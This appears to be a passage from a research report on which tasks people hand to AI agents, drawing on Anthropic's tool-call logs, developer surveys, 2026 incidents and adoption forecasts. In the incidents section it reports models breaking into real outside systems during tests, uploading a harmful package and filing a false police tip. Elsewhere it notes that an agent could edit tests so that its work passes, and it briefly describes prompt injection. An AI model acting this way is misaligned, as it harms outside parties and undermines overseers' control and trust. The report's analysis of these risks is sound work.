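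Developers can also build a machine that handles its surroundings as they are. Krieger, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, compared STAR to a robot that learns to drive along a carefully mapped route, and SRT-H to one that learns to drive on any road. If the second approach works in living patients, a task's predictability will matter less with each generation of machines, and the grade of 0 that now separates suturing from the rest will no longer predict deployment.

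## What people hand to AI agents: usage logs, surveys and incidents

AI agents leave a much larger record than the twelve clinical tasks do, because a computer can log each action as it happens. An agent acts through tool calls, which are single requests to run a command, search a folder or send a message, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has graded almost a million of them. Such logs are good evidence of what people delegate but much weaker evidence of whether the delegation was safe, since few of them record the consequences of an action.

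### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines two sources. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers who build agents on the company's models. Anthropic can see each of these calls but can't connect them into whole jobs. The other is Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. Anthropic can follow its sessions from beginning to end, but almost all the work is on software.

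Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so a Claude model graded each call from its context. It scored risk from 1 (a mistake has no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm), and autonomy also from 1 to 10. It also judged whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible.

By these grades, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

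The 0.8% doesn't by itself show that people keep irreversible actions to themselves, because it has no baseline. A programmer working without AI also opens files, edits them and runs tests many times for every release, so most steps in the work are reversible whoever takes them. To show that people hold back the irreversible steps, Anthropic would need to know how common those steps are in the work people didn't delegate.

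A tool call is also a very small unit. If a job takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs include at least one irreversible action. The calls probably aren't independent, since an agent that answers customers may send emails all day while one that edits code sends none, so the real share could be much lower. Counting calls could also exaggerate software's lead. If a coding job takes 50 calls and any other job takes five, an even split of calls means only one job in 11 is coding. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many successive calls.

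Grading errors also matter when a figure is this small. If the model wrongly marked one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes alone would produce 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Missing irreversible calls would make the figure too low. Anthropic knows more about the direction of the error for human involvement. In manual checks, the model was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. But a customer may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

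People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This may be partly because approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

Anthropic grouped similar calls and published the groups with the highest average risk or autonomy. The last column here applies the definition of reversibility given earlier and is not part of Anthropic's data:

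| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk | Can someone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 | Yes, the agent mostly reads |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 | No, only trade again at a new price |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 | No, but little harm follows |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 | No |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 | Usually, by restoring the old version |
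| Showing patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 | No, if the wrong person sees them |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 | No |

Reversibility poorly predicts how much direction people give agents across these groups. People let agents send reminders almost independently, though a reminder can't be unsent, but give them more direction on bug fixes, which a team can usually withdraw. The size of the possible harm, $H$ in the delegation rule, predicts this better.

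But the table exaggerates the trade-off between risk and autonomy because it lists only the groups that score highest on one scale or the other. Such a list will tend to pair high risk with low autonomy even if the two are unrelated overall. Anthropic's riskiest group scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although the company suspects that many of the riskiest groups are security tests. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

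### From approving each step to watching

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user switched approvals off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping).

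Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but new and experienced users may also differ in other ways. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and users that keen may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. Following the same users over time, and excluding those who gave up early, would help separate the effect of experience from differences between users.

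The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than about 45 minutes by early January 2026. This increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Some of the oversight therefore depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure, which doesn't help when it is confident but wrong.

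Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users accept 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

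Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In the delegation rule, $d$ would be 0.14 for the testers and 0.89 for the program. Adding a person to the program raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the program missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes and the program's had been independent.

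These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also has data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, so they may have used each for different work, and another model graded the harm. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that the program is the better safeguard, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

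Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans but 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan because of taste rather than an error, but the gap suggests that review before work begins is more effective when people see the whole proposal, as a surgeon does before bone milling, than when they see it in many small pieces.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Auto mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Later logs are therefore a poorer test of whether people avoid delegating irreversible actions, because the software will already have stopped many of them. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

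### How much of the code still needs a person

Other companies have published less detail, mostly about how much code AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives Google's share as 25% in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% most recently, and says human developers review the code. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* adds that Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, and that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. Meta's figure is a target and Microsoft's covers only some projects, so these numbers can't be used to rank the companies.

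In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported figures that come closer to measuring autonomy. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises them. By September, AI was making 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote parts themselves.

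"Fully autonomous" means fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so it still allows some human direction. The 88.1% is not an error rate, because a developer who gives three instructions may be refining an initially vague idea. The figures suggest a division of labour like that of clinical robots, in which the machine does most of the execution and a person keeps much of the planning. DeepMind's agents would rank near the top of the scale in a census that graded only execution, but most would rank in the middle if it graded planning.

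Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now control part of the laboratory's computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Computing time can't be recovered once used, but a budget limits the loss in advance, much as small doses limit the harm an insulin pump can do. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the size of the agents' share.

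### Agents that companies put to work

Company logs cover one supplier each. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, to see how organisations in general use them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in pilots with users. This report doesn't count pilots as deployed, so some of those systems, and six of the 20 interview cases, fall outside its definition.

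Most of the builders limited their agents' autonomy. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works independently within each step but can't change the order.

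People also do most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining them. With so few answers, the 74% could easily be anything from 57% to 86% even in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events for agent builders. The interviews took place in 2025, and limits on steps may have loosened since. Pan and colleagues present the numbers as evidence of how builders think, not as fixed rates.

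The interviews are more useful than the percentages for understanding the three task properties, because they describe what builders do when a task scores badly on them. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Other teams let agents write code in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes affect nothing else, and check the code automatically before it leaves. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, since errors do less harm there and experts are close by. Just over half of the surveyed systems served employees.

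These builders made actions easier to reverse and check, just as surgical teams clamp a leg to make it predictable. The only team of the 20 that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox with rigorous automatic tests. A grade for "handling a fault in a live system" would be misleading unless it specified whether the agent may change anything.

Verifiability is the hardest task property to engineer. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case in which fast automatic verification exists, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. The insurance agent gets feedback through refused payments and delayed treatment, long after it has finished the paperwork. It is still in use, with people reviewing its work. Poor verifiability seems to have limited how much these agents may do alone, but not to have prevented their use.

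Agents in this survey were spread across several fields, not concentrated in software. Of the 69 respondents who answered, 48% listed technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services; they could name more than one field. Much of the difference from Anthropic's logs is probably because the logs count actions and the survey counts systems. A bank may have one agent that takes a few steps per customer, while one programmer's agent takes hundreds in an afternoon.

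### What people say they would delegate

Researchers surveyed people's preferences before anyone had such agents. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house, and asked American online workers how much of each task they would give to AI. The choices were 1 (no AI), 2 (the person leads and AI assists), 3 (AI leads and the person assists) and 4 (full automation). The most common answer was 2. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more. With five answers per task, an average that high would have required at least three people to choose full automation.

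Respondents also rated each task on statements about motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. The risk ratings showed no significant correlation, even though they included the survey's closest measure of predictability, a statement that an unpredictable environment would probably make the task fail. People most wanted to keep tasks that need social skills or creativity.

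The trust result is less informative than it sounds, because one of the trust statements was that the AI could reliably complete the task. People prefer to delegate what they think a machine can do, and their 2019 beliefs about what machines can do are out of date. Respondents also disagreed widely about whether to delegate the same task, and "Breaking up with your romantic partner" was among the most contentious. Lubars and Tan didn't ask how reversible a task was or how easy it was to check.

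The 2026 student study did vary reversibility. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, and rated each task afterwards from 1 to 5:

| Task | Stakes | Label in the study | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
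| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email and had by far the strongest wish for approval there. The study labelled both the email and the submission check "irreversible", and the check had higher stakes, yet students treated it like the harmless tasks. The difference was that the agent sent the email itself, but for the assignment it only identified the right file, so the student could look before submitting anything. The biopsy robot also leaves the final step to the doctor. Under the definitions used here, the agent's part of the submission check is reversible, so the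 study fits the view that people want control over irreversible steps better than its labels suggest.

The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. The agent also sent it without showing a preview, which all 20 students named as the riskiest part of the task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review. Testing the same email with and without a preview would show how much of the reaction was to the missing check.

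When asked in general terms, the students agreed strongly (4.6 out of 5) that they would like to approve important actions. Anthropic's testers could approve or reject commands, and they accepted about 86% of the dangerous ones. The two groups differ, and students may check an email to a professor more carefully than a line of code. But wanting control is weak evidence that people will use it well, so designers who rely on approval for safety should test whether users notice a bad action among many good ones.

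### Why software came first

Code in a well-run project rates at the top on nearly every property. The agent works on its own copy, which only it changes, so predictability is high. Version control keeps every earlier version, so a developer can undo a bad edit in seconds. Tests and a colleague's review come before release. Checks after release are less complete, because users may take months to find a fault that the tests missed.

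The need for a machine sorted the widely used clinical tasks best, but it does poorly here. Programmers can write code well by hand, so the strict necessity hypothesis would have predicted little autonomy. The difference from bone milling is probably how much of a person's time the machine takes. A surgeon stays beside an active robot, while a developer can leave an agent working and inspect the result later. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had agents that could work without anyone waiting for them. Reversibility makes this possible, since a check can wait only if a mistake does no lasting harm in the meantime. Reversibility may therefore matter more for making delegation worthwhile than for making it acceptable. However, the typical Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds, which is hardly long enough for a developer to walk away.

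A simpler explanation for software's lead is that developers build the agents, understand their faults and try them first, so agents might have started with code even if code were hard to check. Anthropic notes that software engineers were the first to use these tools at scale, and that adoption may be slower in law, medicine or finance, where work is harder to test. If the verifier's law is right, tests also made models unusually good at code during training, so people may delegate code simply because the models succeed at it.

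Comparisons that hold one factor still while changing the other could separate these accounts:

| Comparison | If checking and undoing matter most | If developers' familiarity matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The same developers, on projects with and without thorough tests | More autonomy where tests are thorough | About the same autonomy |
| The same developers, on code and on their own email | More autonomy for code | Similar autonomy for both |
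| Non-developers, on bookkeeping that must balance and on open-ended advice | Bookkeeping goes first | Both come late, at a similar pace |
| The same developers, before and after losing the ability to undo changes | Autonomy falls | Autonomy stays the same |

The model's success rate would need to be similar on both sides of each comparison, or the result could reflect the model's ability instead. Companies that run coding agents already have much of the data for the first row, because their logs record both approvals and test runs.

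The limited evidence suggests that both familiarity and the task matter. Within software, approvals fall as users gain experience, though the doubts about selection apply. The students were all equally new to OpenClaw, yet they wanted far more control over the email task than over the others.

A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Scientific American). Task properties could explain this, since experiments are slow and use up materials, but cost could explain it just as well, since AI needs a robot to do physical lab work.

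### Two incidents in 2026

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how much people delegate, and much of the scarcer evidence of harm comes from companies' reports on themselves. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly.

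On paper, a simulated test gets the best possible grades because its designers control the surroundings and can delete everything afterwards. But those grades applied to the intended setting, and the models were working in another one. As with a faulty registration in bone milling, the remedy is an independent check of the connection before the work starts. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not provide that check, and may make things worse by giving the model a reason to dismiss evidence that it isn't.

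Anthropic's February study found the same ambiguity in its logs, where researchers could not tell which risky actions had real effects and which were part of a test. If neither the agent nor an analyst can reliably distinguish the two, a reversibility grade that assumes a simulation is only as reliable as the evidence for the simulation.

The second incident did little damage. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in October. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from October, Anthropic described this as one of several unintended actions on real websites and called the overall impact minimal. The company suspended live internet access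 for all its internal evaluations.

A tip to the police is hard to correct later. The sender can withdraw it, but by then detectives may have spent days on it or questioned someone. How much a withdrawal helps depends almost entirely on how soon it arrives, and after two months it would have helped very little. A filter at the receiving end, which Anthropic neither built nor controlled, limited the harm.

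Late detection also lets an error repeat. An agent that made a similar mistake once a week would make about nine in two months if nobody checked. Logging every action prevents this only if a person or program examines the logs while the work is still going on. In 2026, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks. METR reported that training runs were not monitored at all when the testing began.

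Neither incident gives an error rate. Anthropic disclosed both incidents itself and, as with radiotherapy accidents, the number reported depends on how carefully people look for them. Both happened during testing, while researchers rather than customers were in charge, so they are poor evidence about ordinary use. They do show that isolation and later correction, the two safeguards that make software work look easy to delegate, can fail without anyone noticing at the time.

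## Forecasting which tasks AI agents will be given next

Usage logs cover tasks that people have already handed over, so they can't show whether companies will soon let AI agents pay refunds. The clinical cases offer some guidance. Unpredictable surroundings seem to keep machines out of hospitals, and whether the machines that get in become ordinary care depends mostly on need and payment. Twelve tasks are weak evidence for a rule, so a forecaster should give a range of dates and make a forecast that later events can prove wrong.

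### A procedure in five steps

1. Define the task and the outcome. "Agents will handle refunds" could mean anything from drafting a reply to sending money, so no event could contradict it. A survey could settle "by the end of 2029, half of large retailers will let an agent pay refunds of up to 100 dollars with nobody approving them one by one".
2. Grade that version of the task for predictability, reversibility and verifiability, ideally before finding out whether anyone has automated it.
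3. Look for a place to put a check before the first step that nobody can undo. Then ask whether the check would repeat the agent's mistakes, as a second copy of the same model reading the same invoice probably would.
4. Find out who pays for the agent, who gains from it and who answers for its mistakes. If these are different parties, expect delay, as with sedation and eye screening.
5. Take a range of dates from comparable cases, and adjust it for the ways in which agents differ from those cases.

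The first step also specifies how much harm the task could cause. In Anthropic's logs, the size of the possible harm seemed to explain how much freedom people gave agents better than reversibility did. Issuing refunds of up to $100 is therefore a different task from issuing refunds of up to $100,000.

### How long the clinical machines took

| Machine | First use in patients | US authorisation | Wide use |
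|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | 1980 | 1985 | After a 2002 trial |
| Pump that raises and lowers insulin | Before 2016 | 2016 | By about 2021 |
| Active bone mill | 1992 | 2008 | No |
| Prostate-cutting robots | 1991 (PROBOT) | 2017 (AquaBeam) | Unclear |
| Hair-harvesting robot | Before 2011 | 2011 | No |
| Sedation machine | Before 2011 | 2013 | No, withdrawn in 2016 |
| Eye-screening software | Before 2018 | 2018 | No |

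For the three machines with both dates known, 5, 16 and 26 years passed between first use and authorisation. Most of that delay doesn't carry over to office work, since no regulator has to clear a program before a shop lets it pay refunds. The gap between authorisation and wide use is more relevant because it depends on buyers, payment and habit. It was about 5 years for insulin pumps and 17 for defibrillators. Of the five machines authorised at least ten years ago, only the insulin pump reached wide use within ten years of authorisation. One in five is a reasonable starting estimate, but with five cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%.

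Software moved much faster. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% in 2026, so the fast end of the range is about two years. The slow end is 17 years. Pan and colleagues found agents already working in finance and corporate services in 2025, mostly with people checking them. Counting from 2025, wide unattended use would arrive between 2027 and 2042. The other steps have to narrow this very wide range.

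### Where the comparison with surgical robots fails

Evidence about AI agents can build up much faster than evidence about surgical robots. Surgeons took 25 years to perform 17,000 hip replacements with ROBODOC, while a refund desk with 1,000 requests a day would give an agent that many cases in 17 days. Ruling out a rate of serious errors above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without one, or three days of refunds, provided someone checks every case. But those results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. When the developer replaces the model a few months later, the company has to start counting again or assume that the new version makes no new mistakes.

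A company can also copy its code and let an agent attempt the whole job on the copy first, which a surgeon cannot do with a patient's hip. The copy is nearly perfect for a program but less so for a live system, because it lacks the real traffic and customers. Zhu and Cai find that researchers have tested agents' ability to recover from mistakes mainly in settings they can reset, so good results there may not carry over to a bank's live accounts.

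The same fault can repeat across thousands of runs. Suppose 10,000 companies each run the same bookkeeping agent once, and 1% of runs go wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 runs fail, and an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If instead there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that spoils every run, the average loss is the same, but either all the runs fail or none do. A shared fault is easier to find because checking any one run reveals it, but this helps only if someone checks before the rest have finished. Releasing the agent to 1% of cases first is an easy way to allow time for that check.

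An error in one piece of work can also spread to work that builds on it. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after it released a set of results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Unlike the robot working on bone, an agent can be deliberately deceived, because strangers write much of what it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an invoice, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out research priorities after a safety meeting in Singapore, name reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Testing on ordinary cases gives little protection against prompt injection,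 because an attacker looks for the one case in a thousand that works and then repeats it. A forecaster should probably lower the predictability grade by one whenever strangers can write what the agent reads and benefit from misleading it.

AI agents improve within months, while a milling robot cuts about as well in its tenth year as in its first. An agent's failure at a task in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that agents will fail at it in 2028, and a forecaster needs to know how fast the models are improving.

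### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed measuring a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year.

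The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

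Forecasters did reasonably well on this measure over a single year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The post describes this forecast as already too low, because a model released soon afterwards had scored about 12 hours.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily work unsupervised for 27 hours. Zhu and Cai point out that the test tasks are comparatively clean and that most employers need far better than 50% reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability directly, using 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if a model answered every variant correctly on every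 try, those five averaged 85.8%, so on average they got at least one answer wrong in about 19 of the 136 groups.

The questions make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. But each is a single question, while an agent takes many steps and has more chances to make a mistake. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. That matters for agents that work by looking at a screen.

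Agents succeed less often on companies' own work than on benchmarks. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so they may have become better at choosing which ones to hand over. Results vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

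In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates benchmark scores to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam answers. If a quarter of them were, no agent could reach 80% success on the set.

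An agent with a low success rate can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour task and the researcher can tell in 15 minutes whether it did. Delegating saves 1.4 hours on average before subtracting the time spent checking, so it's worthwhile even though the agent usually fails. If checking takes two hours, the researcher loses more than half an hour per task on average. The easier a task is to verify, the less reliable an agent has to be before people use it. According to the verifier's law, agents also get good at such tasks faster.

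The recent record fits that law. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" on that task in a year, but METR expects this ability to remain hard to measure.

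### Five tasks, ranked

These grades use the same scale as the clinical table, from 0 (low) to 2 (high). Another grader might easily differ by a point. Refunds and purchasing score a point lower on predictability because deception is possible.

| Order of wide use | Task | Predictability | Reversibility | Check before commitment | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code migration with a test suite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
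| 2 | Customer refunds up to 100 dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Account reconciliation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Changes to live infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Unattended purchasing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Code migration means moving a program to a newer language or framework. The old version keeps running during the migration, so developers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. The company that pays for the agent both saves programmers' time and bears the cost of mistakes. The main weakness is that an agent with permission to edit the tests could make them pass without fixing the program, so someone has to lock the tests first. If programmers in well-tested projects are still reading every migrated line at the end of 2027, while agents issue refunds without supervision, this task doesn't belong at the top of the ranking.

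Refunds rank second despite mediocre grades because each mistake costs little. Suppose the average refund is 40 dollars and the agent wrongly pays 3% of requests, a loss of 1.20 dollars per request. An employee who takes five minutes at 30 dollars an hour costs 2.50 dollars per request. Having someone spend two minutes checking each decision would cost 1 dollar and, if it caught half the errors, save 60 cents, so the shop does better without the check.

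Fraud changes this calculation. If word spreads of a phrase that makes the agent pay, 2,000 claims in one night would cost the shop $80,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would protect the shop better than a tired employee approving each claim. Ranking this task second would be wrong if retailers tried it and returned to individual approval within a year or two because of fraud.

In account reconciliation, the agent matches a company's own records against its bank statement. Last month's records no longer change, and an accountant can undo a wrong match until the accounts go out. Checking that the totals agree can miss errors. If an agent credits one customer's $500 payment to another customer's $500 invoice, the totals still agree, and the first customer gets a reminder for a bill they have already paid. An agent could also make the totals agree by adding an adjustment that nobody can justify.

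Reconciliation ranks after refunds mainly because directors sign the accounts and auditors examine them, so someone with a reputation to lose will want to check the work. If auditors accepted unattended reconciliation before shops accepted unattended refunds, it would show that liability matters less than this ranking assumes.

The need is greater for live infrastructure, meaning the servers and databases behind a running service, because a fault at three in the morning can't wait for someone to wake up. The engineers in charge already use agents. Engineers can restore most settings, but Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible action. Companies will probably let agents restart machines and restore old versions long before they let them delete anything, much as insulin pumps could withhold insulin before they could add it. If companies let agents spend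 money unattended before they let them change live systems overnight, the fourth and fifth places should swap.

Unattended purchasing comes last because it saves little, since a person can approve an order in about a minute. The agent also faces sellers who gain if it chooses badly, and shopping sites often require reading a screen, which models do least reliably. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent with tests may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates an account by reading the screen. Tomašev and colleagues add that monitoring an agent on high-consequence tasks can cost more than having a person do them.

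It also isn't clear whether the buyer, the seller, the card company or the agent's developer should bear the loss when an agent orders the wrong thing. If one of them agreed to cover such losses and unattended purchasing then spread before 2029, the forecast that ranks it last would be wrong. Reordering the same item from the same supplier at an agreed price is a different task with much better grades, and agents may be given it years earlier.

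### Deployed, and deployed safely

Agents can be widely used for a task long before anyone knows whether they do it safely. German hospitals used ROBODOC for years before Honl's trial reported the dislocations. Agents record every action, so evidence about their safety could come sooner, but the companies that hold the records have little reason to publish the failures.

The ranges below are meant to contain the true date about 80% of the time. "Wide use" means that half of large companies with the task let an agent finish most cases without a person approving each one. "Shown to be safe" means that someone independent has counted the agent's errors in ordinary use and found them no worse than those of people doing the same job.

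| Task | Wide use | Shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Code migration with a test suite | 2026–2028 | 2027–2030 |
| Customer refunds up to 100 dollars | 2027–2031 | 2029–2036 |
| Account reconciliation | 2028–2032 | 2028–2034 |
| Changes to live infrastructure | 2028–2036 | 2032–2042 |
| Unattended purchasing | 2029–2042 | 2031–2042 |

These are judgements within the 2027 to 2042 range, with code migration earlier because agents started on code first. The order changes between the columns, with refunds falling behind reconciliation because the shop sees only one of the two kinds of mistake. If the agent wrongly pays a refund, the payment appears in the accounts, but a customer it wrongly refuses may give up. The customer then bears the loss and the shop saves money, so the shop has little reason to look for such cases. An independent tester would have to submit genuine claims and count the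 refusals.

Infrastructure falls to last place because its worst errors are rare and large. An agent could make 10,000 good changes and then cause an outage that costs more than all of them saved. To rule out a rate above one such outage per 10,000 changes, a tester would need to see about 30,000 changes without one, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before then. Purchasing ranks higher because a spending limit caps how much the agent can lose.

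### Will capability override these limits?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI adoption will be slow. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider social process through which adoption grows. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades, particularly where safety is critical. The British magazine *Prospect* summarises two of their examples: hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

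In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit it more than capability does. The best new evidence for this view comes from inside the AI companies, which have the most skilled users and few outside rules. Even there, the 80% horizon seems to be minutes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but added that people still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

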